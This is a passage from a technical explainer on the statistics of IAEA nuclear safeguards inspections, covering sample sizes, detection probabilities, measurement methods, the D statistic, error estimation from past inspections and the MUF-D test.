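This protection depends on using the same beta everywhere. The manual gives an example in which a thief takes 60% of the goal amount by emptying items and hides the rest in some other way. With beta at 0.05 in every stratum, the inspectors miss the emptied items with probability 0.05^0.6, or 0.166. If a shortage of inspectors or equipment raises beta to 0.50 in just one stratum, and that stratum holds enough material, the thief can take the whole 60% from there. The probability of missing it rises to 0.50^0.6, or 0.660. The chance of detection therefore falls from 83% to 34%, even though the inspectors check the other strata as thoroughly as before.

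Such a gap could arise from a fairly ordinary attempt to reduce inspection work. In stratum 1 of the uranium plant, raising beta from 0.05 to 0.50 would reduce the sample from 470 items to 111. An inspector who expected thefts to be spread evenly over the plant might consider that reasonable, but a thief who knew about the smaller sample would steal from stratum 1.

The same applies when inspectors check one stratum at the high level and another at the low level. If the second stratum holds at least the goal amount, a thief who can choose where to steal can take that amount from it with only a 20% chance of detection, regardless of the average level across the plant.

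### Fixing the list and drawing the sample

The formulas also assume that every item has the same chance of selection and that the thief cannot predict which ones the inspectors will choose. Inspectors therefore need a complete list of the items in the stratum, numbered from 1 to N, before the draw. The operator must not be able to change the list afterwards, or they could correct the entries for the selected drums and leave the other false entries alone. A drum missing from the list cannot be selected, so inspectors also count the items and compare the total with the records.

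The IAEA manual allows inspectors who know the total number of items (N) and the number to check (n) in advance to request a computer-generated random selection before they travel. They must then keep the selected numbers secret until the operator has handed over the final list. Once the checks begin, seals or cameras can help ensure that nobody presents the same full drum twice under different numbers.

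Inspectors should not pick the drums by eye. If they choose the ones that are easiest to reach, a thief will empty drums at the back of the store. The manual also warns that people find it difficult to select at random unaided. Taking every fifth drum is quick, but anyone who works out the starting point can predict the rest of the sample. Choosing whole groups of neighbouring drums reduces the time spent locating them, but Piepel and Brouns note that this method often requires a larger sample for the same detection probability.

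The manual shows how to properly draw the 48 items to check in the plutonium store. The inspector starts at an arbitrary place in a printed table of random numbers, reads down the column, and uses the last three digits of each entry, skipping repeats and numbers above 360. In the example, three numbers came up twice, so the inspector needed 51 entries of 360 or below to get 48 different items.

The manual also gives a method for inspectors with a pocket calculator. They choose a three-digit decimal as a starting value, or seed, multiply it by 997 and keep only the part after the decimal point. For a stratum of 360 items, they halve the result and read its first three decimal places as an item number. To get the next number, they repeat the process from the unhalved decimal. With the manual's seed of 0.298, the first two items selected are 53 and 341.

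This method has a serious flaw that the manual doesn't mention. For a stratum of this size, any three-digit seed produces either only odd numbers or only even ones. Every number in the manual's worked example is odd. An operator who knew the method could list 22 empty items on even-numbered lines. Half of all possible seeds would then miss every one of them, so the chance of escaping detection would be at least 50%, not the 5% given by the formula. Using a seed with more digits or the printed table removes the pattern.

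## Dividing the sample between coarse and precise measurements

The basic sample size formula assumes that inspectors recognise every false item they pick, which is reasonable for an empty drum but not for one missing 7% of its powder. Precise measurements would reveal the smaller loss, but they are slow and expensive, so inspectors use quick methods on most of the sample and precise ones on the rest.

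### What each method can recognise

To find gross defects, inspectors count the items and do a simple check, such as tipping a drum or holding a radiation detector against it to confirm that it contains uranium. For partial defects, they use portable non-destructive assay, which estimates the content from the radiation that comes through the container wall. For bias defects, they weigh the item and send a small sample of the material to a laboratory.

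An equipment overview in NEI Magazine, a trade publication, puts the relative uncertainty of non-destructive assay at 1–10% and that of laboratory analysis at 0.1–1%. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) assumes similar values in an example with cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process: 15% for the coarse method, 2–10% for the intermediate one and 0.1–0.5% for the precise one. Not every stratum needs all three methods. The IAEA checks uranium hexafluoride for gross and partial defects, and uranium dioxide powder for bias defects as well, according to *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022).

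The IAEA treats an item as defective if the inspector's reading is more than three standard deviations below the recorded content. This threshold keeps false alarms rare. If a thief has taken a fraction f of the content, and the method has a relative standard deviation δ, the chance of recognising the loss is

1 − Φ[(3δ − f) / ((1 − f)δ)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed error is less than z standard deviations. This is the identification probability. The factor (1 − f) appears because the error is proportional to what remains in the item. The table applies the formula to three methods from the example by Bevill and colleagues.

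| Share missing from the item | Coarse method (δ = 15%) | Portable assay (δ = 5%) | Laboratory analysis (δ = 0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 2% | 89% | 100% |
| 7% | 0.3% | 4% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 98% |

If a thief takes about 7% from every drum in the example fuel plant, a single laboratory analysis will expose the theft, but a portable assay of any one drum will usually miss it.

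### Combining selection with identification

Inspectors may select several false items, and each one gives them another chance to recognise the theft. Burr et al. (2016) therefore write the probability of missing the theft as a sum over i, the number of false items in the sample:

non-detection probability = Σ Aᵢ × Bᵢ

Aᵢ is the chance of drawing exactly i false items under the hypergeometric model. Bᵢ is the chance that the inspectors recognise none of those i items as false.

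Suppose a thief takes 15% of the powder from each of 143 of the 300 drums, one significant quantity in total. Inspectors then measure three drums by portable assay with δ = 5%. A 15% loss is three standard deviations, so each measurement of a drum with missing powder has an even chance of detecting the loss.

| False drums among the three | Chance of drawing that many (A) | Chance of recognising none (B) | Product |
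|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.142 | 1 | 0.142 |
| 1 | 0.393 | 0.5 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.358 | 0.25 | 0.089 |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.125 | 0.013 |
| **Total** | **1** | | **0.441** |

The inspectors have an 86% chance of selecting at least one false drum, but only a 56% chance of detecting the theft.

The values of B in the table apply when measurement errors are independent. Burr et al. allow for systematic error, which affects all the readings in the same way. An instrument that reads slightly high, for instance, may hide the loss in every drum. If all the error is systematic, the readings of false drums either all show the loss or all miss it. B is then 0.5 however many false drums the sample contains, and the detection probability falls to 43%.

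Bevill and colleagues extend the sum to three methods by counting how many falsified items each method happens to cover, though they assume purely random errors. They repeat the calculation for many numbers of falsified items, from a few emptied items to a small loss from every item, and take the lowest result as the plan's detection probability.

### Precise checks for medium-sized losses

The IAEA's 1982 manual uses a simpler method that an inspector can work out by hand. It replaces the gradual change in identification probability with a cut-off called gamma, and assumes that the coarse test always detects a loss larger than the fraction gamma of an item's content and never a smaller one. If tipping a drum reveals a loss only when more than half the contents are missing, gamma is 0.5. For an instrument with a numerical reading, the manual suggests setting gamma at four standard deviations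 of the measurement error, so a standard deviation of 5% gives a gamma of 0.20.

A thief who knows this will take just under gamma from each item. With x for the average content of an item, that yields gamma × x per item, and collecting the goal amount M requires M/(gamma × x) items. Putting this number of defects into the basic formula gives the number of precise measurements:

n = N × (1 − beta^(gamma × x/M))

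Inspectors measure each selected item on a continuous scale but use the result only to decide whether the item is defective. The manual calls this variables inspection in the attributes mode.

In the manual's stratum of 12,000 uranium items, a gamma of 0.20 means a thief would take almost 4 kg from each of about 375 items to collect the goal amount of 1,500 kg. For a 95% chance of selecting at least one of those items, inspectors need 12,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/375)) = 95.48 precise measurements, which rounds up to 96. They also need the 470 coarse checks that protect against emptied items.

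A better coarse test reduces the number of precise measurements. If the inspectors could only tip the containers, gamma would be 0.5 and they would need 238 precise measurements instead of 96. The manual advises choosing a high value when gamma is uncertain, so that the precise sample is larger than necessary rather than too small. Setting gamma at four standard deviations is cautious in this sense, since an instrument with a 5% standard deviation would recognise a 20% loss 89% of the time.

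The formula can also give a sample size for a theft that could not happen. For the store of 360 plutonium items, the manual's gamma of 0.04 gives a sample of three precise measurements. But taking 4% from all 360 items would yield only 5.4 kg, less than the 8 kg goal amount. The manual recommends at least three precise measurements in each stratum anyway, because inspectors also use the data for other purposes. One is a test that combines the differences between the operator's and inspectors' figures. That test has its own sample size, and inspectors use the larger of the two.

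### Nested, optimised and two-stage plans

The 96 precise checks can count towards the 470 coarse ones, because a measurement that can reveal a 20% loss will also reveal an empty container. Under this nested plan, inspectors need only 374 separate coarse checks and measure 470 items in total instead of 566. *Feasibility Demonstration of SAMEVAL and MUFEVAL for National Safeguards Inspections* (Lee, 2026) shows the same subtraction in the IAEA's method and in a South Korean one. Nesting reduces only the number of coarse checks, so the benefit is small when each takes a few seconds.

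An optimised plan can reduce the number of precise measurements too. Inspectors first calculate the sample size for each method as if it were the only one used, but a theft goes undetected only if every method misses it. Lee, Kim and colleagues describe how the IAEA adjusts for this. It calculates the chance of missing the theft for each possible number of falsified items and finds the highest value. If that value is above beta, the inspectors increase the number of precise measurements and make fewer coarse ones. If it is below beta, they can often replace some precise measurements with coarse ones, stopping just before the value exceeds beta.

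The IAEA's procedure uses approximations from the early 1990s, when inspectors worked out sample sizes on hand-held calculators. Lee, Kim and colleagues found that these approximations overestimate the sample size, including the number of more precise checks. In *Evaluation of the Revised Sampling Planning Method for National Safeguards Inspection*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) applied an exact calculation to a hypothetical fuel plant. The resulting smaller samples still gave the required detection probability in four diversion scenarios.

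In a two-stage plan, inspectors use the results of the first sample to decide whether to take a second. A general auditing standard from ISO (2022), the international standards body, recommends such plans where inspection is expensive or where the delay and uncertainty of a possible second sample do not matter. They save little under the IAEA's rule that one defect counts as detection, because if inspectors accept a stratum after a clean first sample, that sample must be large enough to reach the target on its own.

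A second stage can be more useful if inspectors use it to remeasure doubtful items. In the 12,000-item stratum, they could lower the alarm level of the 5% instrument from three standard deviations to two and precisely remeasure any item that crosses it. About ten sound items would cross it by chance. The instrument would then detect a 15% loss about as reliably as it previously detected a 20% loss, so gamma could fall to 0.15. The planned precise sample would shrink from 96 items to 72, and the remeasured items would bring the total to about 82. Inspectors would have to keep the doubtful items available, and they could not know in advance how many precise measurements they would make.

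### A pond of spent fuel

Krieger and colleagues' study of spent fuel ponds shows how much work such plans can involve. Reactor operators keep used fuel assemblies under water and may later seal them in dry storage casks. Inspectors can't easily measure the fuel once it is sealed, so they want a high chance of detecting any loss beforehand. The study considers three instruments and gives the time an experienced inspector needs to use each.

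| Instrument | Smallest loss it recognises | Time per assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer for the faint glow of used fuel in water (ICVD) | All the fuel pins | 3 seconds |
| Digital camera for the same glow (DCVD) | About 30% of the pins | 1 minute |
| Gamma-ray tomography (PGET) | One pin | 7 minutes |

Tomography takes so long partly because the operator has to lift each assembly and place it inside the instrument.

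The main example is the pond of 2,500 assemblies described earlier. A significant quantity is four assemblies' worth of pins, and each assembly has 96, so a thief needs 384 pins. The thief has an incentive to stay just below each instrument's cut-off, so inspectors have to plan for three cases.

| Pins taken from each assembly | Assemblies falsified | Instruments that recognise the loss | Checks for 90% detection |
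|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 14 | Tomography | 379 |
| 95 | 5 | Tomography and camera | 922 |
| 96 | 4 | All three | 1,094 |

In a nested plan that covers all three cases, inspectors measure 379 assemblies by tomography, another 543 by camera and 172 by viewer. The total of 1,094 is the same as if they were looking only for empty assemblies, but most of the checks now need a slower instrument. Krieger and colleagues estimate that the measurements would take about 53 hours, which they call unrealistic. They add that experienced inspectors have recently needed about two minutes per assembly with the camera, which would add nine hours. Even a plan with a 50% chance of detection would take about 17 hours.

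Nesting saves about seven hours compared with three separate samples, almost all of it camera time. Replacing the approximate sample size formula with an exact search saves one tomography measurement.

A good intermediate instrument saves far more. In a second example, a pond has 2,000 assemblies with 4 kg of plutonium each, and inspectors again want 90% detection. With only the viewer and tomography, they need 1,072 tomography measurements, because a thief can defeat the viewer by leaving one pin in each assembly. If they replace the viewer with the camera, they need 560 tomography measurements and 808 camera checks. At the study's measurement times, this cuts the total from about 125 hours to 79.

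Quick checks cannot make up for a lack of precise ones. If inspectors in this second pond examined 20 assemblies by tomography and the other 1,980 with the viewer, they would have only about a 3% chance of detecting a thief who left some pins in each assembly.

These results depend on the assumed cut-offs and leave out a thief who replaces the stolen pins with dummies that give a similar signal. In practice, the probability of recognition rises gradually rather than jumping from zero to certainty at one point. Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification*, report that it followed an S-shaped curve in experiments with research reactor fuel.

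Joyce and colleagues also corrected an error in the pond study. Krieger and colleagues had considered a thief who takes 4 pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 pins from each of 10 others. They calculated a detection probability of 91% if inspectors chose the tomography sample first, but 85% if they chose the camera sample first. Joyce and colleagues simulated the inspection thousands of times and got 91% in both cases. Krieger and colleagues had overlooked that tomography, when used second, can still detect the 10 assemblies with 30 missing pins. Joyce's team, which included Krieger, then proved that the order makes no difference, so inspectors can use whichever order is more convenient.

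Another example in the pond study shows a limit to the rule that separate samples protect the total. One pond holds 217 assemblies with 1.5 kg of plutonium each and 297 with 3 kg each. The plan gives at least 90% detection if a thief takes all 8 kg from either group, but detection falls to 88% if the thief takes 2 kg from the lighter group and 6 kg from the heavier one. The rule relies on the number of falsified items falling in proportion to the amount taken, but a thief cannot falsify a fraction of an assembly. Emptying two of the heavier assemblies yields exactly 6 kg, while taking 8 kg from that group requires a third. A few extra checks in each group raise detection to 90% for this split, although Krieger and colleagues found another split for which it was 89.8%.

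The effect can be larger when detection targets are low. In the enrichment plant example by Bevill and colleagues, each cylinder of enriched uranium contains 0.8 of a significant quantity, and inspectors check 44 of the 500 cylinders. A thief who empties one cylinder and takes the remaining 0.2 of a significant quantity from the depleted uranium has an 11% chance of being caught.

### Planning software

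The IAEA now has a software toolkit called SAMPLAN for these calculations. Bevill, Binner and Norman describe in *SAMPLAN* how the toolkit balances quick non-destructive checks against laboratory samples to reach a target detection probability at the lowest cost, including inspection time, shipping, laboratory work and disruption to the plant. The developers use SAMPLAN as a prototype to refine the algorithms and user interfaces quickly, before other programmers build them into permanent software.

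The same three developers later worked with Krieger to examine whether inspectors could measure fewer items if they also tested the combined difference for each stratum (*The effectiveness of sampling plans*, Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2023). This combined test is better at revealing small losses spread over many items.

South Korea has developed its own program, SAMEVAL, for national inspections. In a conference paper, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a 2025 trial at a uranium fuel plant, where they compared plans from the program's exact and approximate modes with the IAEA's own plan. All three plans called for 137 checks across the plant, of which only three to five were for bias defects.

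The exact and approximate modes of calculation gave similar results. For the uranium hexafluoride cylinders, which needed the most checks, one mode gave 49 gross-defect and 34 partial-defect checks, and the other gave 51 and 32. The plan with fewer partial-defect checks is listed under the exact mode in Lee's slides but under the approximate mode in the paper's table. The results were affected by the assumed measurement errors. The South Korean team had to use general or older values for these because the IAEA keeps its current error estimates for the plant secret.

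## Comparing the operator's measurements with the inspector's

After measuring a sample of items, inspectors compare their figure for each item with the operator's. The two rarely agree exactly, because both contain measurement error. Inspectors check whether any single difference is too large to be due to measurement error, and whether many small differences are in the same direction.

### Testing one item at a time

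The paired difference for an item is the operator's value, O, minus the inspector's value, I. Dividing it by the operator's value gives the relative difference:

d = (O − I) / O

Both figures describe the same drum, so its true content cancels out of the difference d, and d is not affected by some drums in the stratum holding more than others. Any error that the two figures share also cancels. The IAEA's 1982 manual assumes that operators and inspectors use the same procedure to take powder samples. If that procedure always collects powder that is too rich in uranium, both results will be too high and the error will not appear in d.

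Strictly, the difference between the two measurements should be divided by the true content, which nobody knows. The operator's value is a reasonable substitute because operators often use laboratory analysis, which is more precise than the portable instruments inspectors often use. Burr et al. consider this substitution adequate if the operator's relative standard deviation is below about 20%.

The relative standard deviation of the difference d is δ = √(δ_O² + δ_I²), where δ_O and δ_I are the relative standard deviations of the operator's and the inspector's measurements. Both include random and systematic error. The item test signals an alarm if d is larger than about 3δ.

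Suppose inspectors use a portable instrument on some of the 300 drums at the illustrative fuel plant. The differences between their readings and the operator's figures have a random standard deviation of 4 kg and a systematic one of 1 kg. The combined standard deviation is √(4² + 1²), or 4.1 kg, which is 4.7% of a drum's 87.5 kg. The alarm level is three times that, about 14% or 12.4 kg.

A sound drum has about a 0.13% chance of crossing this level. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1.3% for ten sound drums and about 13% for a hundred.

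### Adding up small differences

Now suppose a thief has taken 6.25 kg, about 7%, from every drum. The total is 1,875 kg, or one significant quantity. Inspectors measure ten drums and get these invented results:

| Drum | Operator (kg) | Inspector (kg) | Difference (kg) | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5 | 79.4 | 8.1 | 9.3% |
| 2 | 87.2 | 84.6 | 2.6 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 87.9 | 77.2 | 10.7 | 12.2% |
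| 4 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 4.9 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 87.6 | 80.3 | 7.3 | 8.3% |
| 6 | 87.3 | 88.1 | −0.8 | −0.9% |
| 7 | 87.8 | 75.9 | 11.9 | 13.6% |
| 8 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 5.9 | 6.7% |
| 9 | 87.1 | 83.7 | 3.4 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 87.7 | 79.7 | 8.0 | 9.1% |
| **Mean** | | | **6.2** | |

Every drum passes the item test. But nine of the ten differences are positive, and the average is 6.2 kg. If the other drums are similar, the stratum holds 300 × 6.2 = 1,860 kg less than the records show. This estimate is the D statistic. For a stratum of N items and a sample of n, it is

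D = N × (sum of the n differences) / n

With the errors assumed here, D has a standard deviation of 484 kg when nothing is missing. The observed value is 3.8 standard deviations above zero, which exceeds an alarm level of three.

The IAEA's manual cites a proof that D is the best statistic for detecting a falsification of the same size in every item of a stratum. In 1982 nobody had found an exact solution for falsifications of varying size, but according to the manual, D should do nearly as well.

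D shows only that the two sets of measurements disagree. Inspectors can treat it as an error in the operator's records only if they assume that their own instruments are unbiased, because a detector that reads 7% low would produce much the same table.

When inspectors combine several strata, they add the D values for receipts and beginning inventory and subtract those for shipments and ending inventory. With these signs, an operator can hide a loss by understating receipts or overstating ending inventory, and either makes the total negative. The IAEA therefore tests only for a large negative total. A large positive total doesn't hide a loss, but inspectors would still tell the operator about it because it suggests a faulty measurement system.

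### Why extra measurements eventually stop helping

The standard deviation of D follows from a simple model of the errors. For drum j, with true content μⱼ, the two measurements are

Oⱼ = μⱼ + S_O + R_Oj

Iⱼ = μⱼ + S_I + R_Ij

R stands for random error and S for systematic error. Subtracting the second line from the first removes μⱼ and leaves one combined systematic error, with variance σ_S², and one combined random error, with variance σ_R². Averaging n differences divides the random variance by n but leaves the systematic variance unchanged. Multiplying the average by N multiplies the variance by N², so

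σ_D² = N² × (σ_R²/n + σ_S²)

For the 300 drums, σ_R is 4 kg and σ_S is 1 kg.

| Drums measured | Standard deviation of D (kg) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 484 |
| 40 | 355 |
| 100 | 323 |
| 300 | 308 |

Thirty more measurements reduce the standard deviation by 129 kg, but the last 200 reduce it by only 15 kg. The standard deviation would not fall below 300 kg even if inspectors measured every drum many times. Measuring every drum removes sampling error, as getting an answer from everyone does in a survey, but systematic error remains.

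Inspectors can reduce some systematic error by using several laboratories or calibrations, because errors specific to each one partly average out. In the manual's low-enriched uranium plant, sending the samples to four laboratories instead of one reduces this part of D's standard deviation from 181 kg to 123 kg.

### Errors that grow with the size of the item

The formula above assumes that errors are the same number of kilograms for every item, but in practice they often grow with the amount of material in the item. If the random error is 10%, a 50 kg item has a standard deviation of 5 kg and a 150 kg item has one of 15 kg. The average variance is (25 + 225)/2 = 125, compared with 100 for two items of 100 kg each. Unequal items therefore make D less certain, even when the total is the same.

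Burr et al. give a formula for this case:

σ_D² = (N/n) δ_R² Σμⱼ² + T² δ_S² + ((N − n)/n) N σ_μ² δ_S²

δ_R and δ_S are the combined relative standard deviations of the random and systematic errors, T is the total content of the stratum, and σ_μ is the standard deviation of the items' true contents. The sum covers all N items. The last term arises because a percentage bias has a larger effect when the sample happens to contain large items, and it disappears when inspectors measure everything. The middle term is the systematic limit, which again does not depend on n.

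In their example, the items average 100 units with a standard deviation of 50, the random error is 10% and the systematic error is 2%. The standard deviation of D is 270.8 under the simpler formula and 310.2 when errors grow with content, an increase of 15%. If errors do grow with content, an inspector who set the alarm at three times 270.8 would be setting it at 2.6 standard deviations, and would get about three times as many false alarms as intended.

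Until this work, the IAEA calculated the variance of D as if errors did not depend on content. The 1982 manual already acknowledged that ratios would fit the errors better than differences, but it kept the familiar statistic because changing it would cause too many problems. Inspectors can also take logarithms, which turn percentage errors into errors of constant size, but this is accurate only if the combined relative standard deviation is below about 8%.

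### A plutonium plant at the limit

The manual's mixed oxide plant handles about 1,500 kg of plutonium in a balance period. The systematic part of D has a standard deviation of 4.9 kg, which is about 0.3% of the plutonium handled but more than half a significant quantity.

At a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or 8.1 kg, even with no random error. Falsifying the records by 8 kg moves the expected value of D to just below the threshold, so the test detects it about half the time. The manual concludes that its target of 95% detection is impossible at this plant, however many items the inspectors measure.

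| | Low-enriched uranium plant | Mixed oxide plant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal amount | 1,500 kg uranium | 8 kg plutonium |
| Systematic standard deviation of D | 296 kg | 4.9 kg |
| Goal amount divided by this standard deviation | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Measurements in the manual's plan | 40 | 240 |
| Chance of detecting the goal amount | 95% | About 50% |

The manual uses 240 measurements, a number chosen "somewhat arbitrarily" because a larger one would have made little difference. It also includes an example with a smaller falsification, of 5 kg, and a 2.5% false alarm rate. A plan with 427 measurements would detect this falsification 17% of the time, and so would a plan with 287 laboratory samples and 653 weighings.

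Raising the alarm level lowers the chance of detection further. At three standard deviations, the level Burr et al. use for D, the chance of detecting an 8 kg falsification at this plant would be at most about 8%. Detecting it 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate would require the total standard deviation of D to be no more than about 2.4 kg. The systematic part alone is currently about twice that.

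In another of the manual's examples, inspectors compare 96 pairs of measurements on containers of plutonium oxide arriving at the same plant. The operator's values are lower by an average of 4.68 g per container of about 2 kg. Over 768 containers, this adds up to 3.6 kg, nearly half a significant quantity. A thief would want receipts to be understated, but the standard deviation for this stratum is 3.2 kg, so measurement error can easily explain the difference.

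### When only some items are false

Any sample will show roughly the same average loss when every drum is short by the same amount. When the loss is concentrated in a few drums, D depends heavily on how many of them the inspectors happen to pick.

Suppose the thief takes half the uranium from each of 43 drums, again about 1,880 kg in total. A sample of ten contains none of these drums about 21% of the time, and D is then close to zero. Each of these drums in the sample adds about 1,310 kg to D. Because the number sampled varies by chance, D has a standard deviation of about 1,430 kg, before allowing for the 484 kg from measurement error.

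Franklin (1984), in *The Sampling Distribution of the D Statistic*, derived a general formula for the statistic's variance. It has one term for the random selection of items, which depends on how the discrepancies vary across the whole stratum, and another for the inspector's measurement uncertainty. The formula holds whether the discrepancies come from theft, clerical mistakes or measurement error. Franklin also showed how inspectors can estimate the variance after an inspection from the operator's declared values, their own results and the known uncertainty of their own measurements, without knowing how precise the operator's measurements are.

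The manual's method for planning an inspection is cruder. It multiplies the random variance of D by a factor, usually 4, to allow for a loss that is spread unevenly. In one example for the uranium plant, based on a related test that also includes MUF, raising this factor from 1 to 4 increases the sample from 15 items to 37. The manual gives 4 as a reasonable upper limit, reached when each falsified item is short by about 3.5 times the random standard deviation. The half-empty drums are short by far more than that, but the item test would almost certainly detect any of them in the sample.

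### Using both tests together

The table gives the chance of detecting about 1,900 kg of missing uranium by measuring ten of the 300 drums. It uses the same measurement errors as before and an alarm level of three standard deviations for both tests.

| How the thief takes the uranium | Item test | D test |
|---|---|---|
| All of it from 22 drums | 54% | 54% |
| Half from each of 43 drums | 79% | 57% |
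| About 7% from all 300 drums | 48% | 81% |

With the item test alone, the thief's best choice among these three is to take a little from every drum. If inspectors also test D, taking a little from every drum becomes the riskiest choice and emptying 22 drums becomes the safest. The thief's lowest risk of detection rises only from 48% to 54%, because D cannot reveal the theft when all the sampled drums are full. The D test requires no extra measurements and adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the false alarm rate.

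Burr et al. found a similar pattern with much larger measurement errors, in a stratum of 200 items of which inspectors measured 30. With 10 items falsified, the item test detected the loss 65% of the time and the D test 27%. With 20 falsified, both tests detected it 17% of the time. With 40, the item test detected it 6% of the time and the D test 14%. The falling rates suggest that the total loss stayed the same, so each falsified item lost less as their number grew. One sentence in the paper swaps the 65% and 27% between the tests, which contradicts its conclusion that the item test does better in this case.

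The IAEA's sampling plans have assumed that inspectors use only item tests. Krieger, Bevill and colleagues examined whether adding the D test would allow smaller samples. If it does, the reduction would have to come mainly from the precise measurements used to detect small losses, because inspectors would still need to check the same number of items to find a few empty drums.

### Estimating errors from past inspections

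Both tests require an estimate of how large the measurement errors normally are. Analysts can calculate this from the physics of an instrument and its calibration, but the result is often too low. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, gives the example of a gamma-ray method for measuring enrichment. Its calculated random error was about 1% or less, but comparisons with operators' figures for drums of uranium dioxide showed 2–4%. Detectors behave differently in a plant than in a laboratory, and the drums differ from the calibration standards.

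The IAEA estimates measurement errors from earlier inspections in which the operator and the inspector measured the same items. The spread of the differences within one inspection gives their combined random error. If the average difference changes from one inspection to the next by more than random error would explain, the excess gives the systematic error. These combined figures are enough for the item test and the D test. But analysts need the operator's error separately to judge material unaccounted for (MUF), because MUF depends on the operator's measurements alone.

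Separating the two is difficult because each party usually measures an item only once. The statistician Frank Grubbs published a solution in 1948. If two people measure the same set of drums, their results tend to rise and fall together, because some drums really do contain more than others. The covariance of the two sets of results therefore estimates the variance of the true contents. Subtracting it from the variance of the inspector's results leaves the inspector's random error variance:

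inspector's random variance = variance of I − covariance of O and I

The same calculation with O gives the operator's.

The manual applies this method to 18 containers of sludge from grinding fuel pellets. A laboratory measured the uranium concentration in each container in two ways. The results had variances of 3.43 and 5.75 squared percentage points and a covariance of 1.32. Subtracting the covariance from each variance leaves about 2.1 and 4.4, so the random standard deviations are about 1.5 and 2.1 percentage points.

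The manual warns that such estimates "may be of disappointing quality", especially when the items vary more than the measurement errors do. The estimates can even take impossible values. Burr et al. show real data from three inspections of uranium dioxide drums, with four pairs of measurements per inspection. In two of the inspections, the inspector's results tended to be lower for drums with higher operator values. The covariance was therefore negative, which would mean that the true contents had a negative variance.

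### What a short history does to the tests

*Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) reports simulations of how accurate these estimates are. With five past inspections and ten pairs from each, the estimate of the operator's random error had a relative standard deviation of 8% to 37%, depending on the shape of the error distribution. For systematic error, the figure was about 50%. Systematic error is hard to estimate because each inspection provides only one new example of it, however many drums the inspectors measure. With two inspections and five pairs from each, the figure for random error was also about 50%.

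Poor estimates of measurement errors lead inspectors to choose the wrong sample size. In a simulation by Burr et al., inspectors needed a sample of 22 items to reach a chosen precision for D. When they estimated the errors from only four past pairs of measurements, the calculated sample size was typically wrong by about 13 items. It was wrong by 8 with 15 pairs and by about 6 with 500 pairs.

An alarm set at three standard deviations in either direction gives a false alarm rate of about 0.3%, but only if the inspectors know the true standard deviation. In their overview, Burr and colleagues consider a one-sided test with a target false alarm rate of 5%, which would normally put the alarm at 1.65 standard deviations. If the inspectors estimate the standard deviation from three past inspections with ten pairs each, and the systematic and random errors are equally large, that level has only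 a 38% chance of keeping the true rate at 5% or lower. To be 99% sure of doing so, they would have to set the alarm at 2.94 estimated standard deviations, or at 4.23 if the systematic error were four times as large as the random error. Such high alarm levels let larger losses go undetected. A method that makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution would need data from 130 inspections.

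Grubbs' method also assumes that the operator did not falsify the past data. If an operator had falsified drum values by varying amounts in earlier years, the differences between the operator's and inspector's measurements would have been more scattered, and analysts would have mistaken the extra scatter for measurement error. They would then have set the alarm level too high for later years.

Analysts can improve the estimates by using what they already know, for example that variances cannot be negative and that operators usually measure more precisely than inspectors. Bonner and colleagues do this with a Bayesian method that simulates inspection data for 100,000 combinations of possible error sizes and keeps the 1% whose simulated data best match the real data. The range of the remaining values shows how uncertain the estimate is. In their tests, the 95% ranges contained the true value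 about 95% of the time. When the true error sizes varied 1.3 times as widely as assumed, that share fell to about 90%.

### Performance values and target values

The estimates from past inspections are called performance values. They describe how well particular methods have worked on particular materials, so the IAEA can use them to set alarm levels and plan samples.

The International Target Values are published benchmarks. For each combination of method and material, they give the random and systematic uncertainty that a competent laboratory or inspection team should achieve in routine work. Planners can use them for a new plant or instrument with no measurement history, and operators can compare their own performance with them. The overview by Burr and colleagues cites the 2010 edition, *International Target Values 2010 for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials*.

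Benchmarks also prevent an operator from benefiting from poor measurements. If alarm levels depended only on a plant's own record, careless measurement would raise them and make theft easier to hide. Under the 1982 manual, if the uncertainty calculated for a plant's whole material balance is larger than the international standard, inspectors test MUF against the standard instead, and the IAEA tells the state that the measurements are not good enough. The manual suggests judging inspectors' measurements in a similar way, by the variance of D. It adds that this may matter more than checking the operator's, because verification errors will increasingly limit what safeguards can detect as plants grow larger.

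## Testing for missing material and false records together

An operator who lets part of a loss appear in MUF and hides the rest with false records may keep both MUF and D small enough to seem normal. Inspectors can counter this by subtracting D from MUF. The result, MUF-D, estimates the whole loss, no matter how the operator divided it.

### One loss in three sets of books

The IAEA's 1982 manual shows this with an example in which there is no measurement error and inspectors check everything. A plant begins with 1,000 units, receives 500 and ships 800, so it should end with 700. After the inspectors verify the beginning inventory, the operator removes 100 units, leaving 600. The table shows three ways of recording this.

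| | Honest books | Fully false books | Partly false books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning inventory | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Plus receipts | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Minus recorded shipments | 800 | 800 | 820 |
| Minus recorded ending inventory | 600 | 700 | 630 |
| **MUF** | **100** | **0** | **50** |
| **D** | **0** | **−100** | **−50** |
| **MUF-D** | **100** | **100** | **100** |

The D test alone would miss the loss when the operator's records are accurate, and the MUF test alone would miss it when the records are falsified to hide all of it. In the last column, the operator overstates shipments by 20 units and ending inventory by 30, so each statistic shows only half the loss.

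MUF-D is 100 each time because the operator's figures cancel. D is the operator's balance minus the balance that inspectors would calculate from their own measurements, so subtracting D from the operator's MUF leaves the inspectors' balance. When inspectors measure only a sample, both D and MUF-D are estimates.

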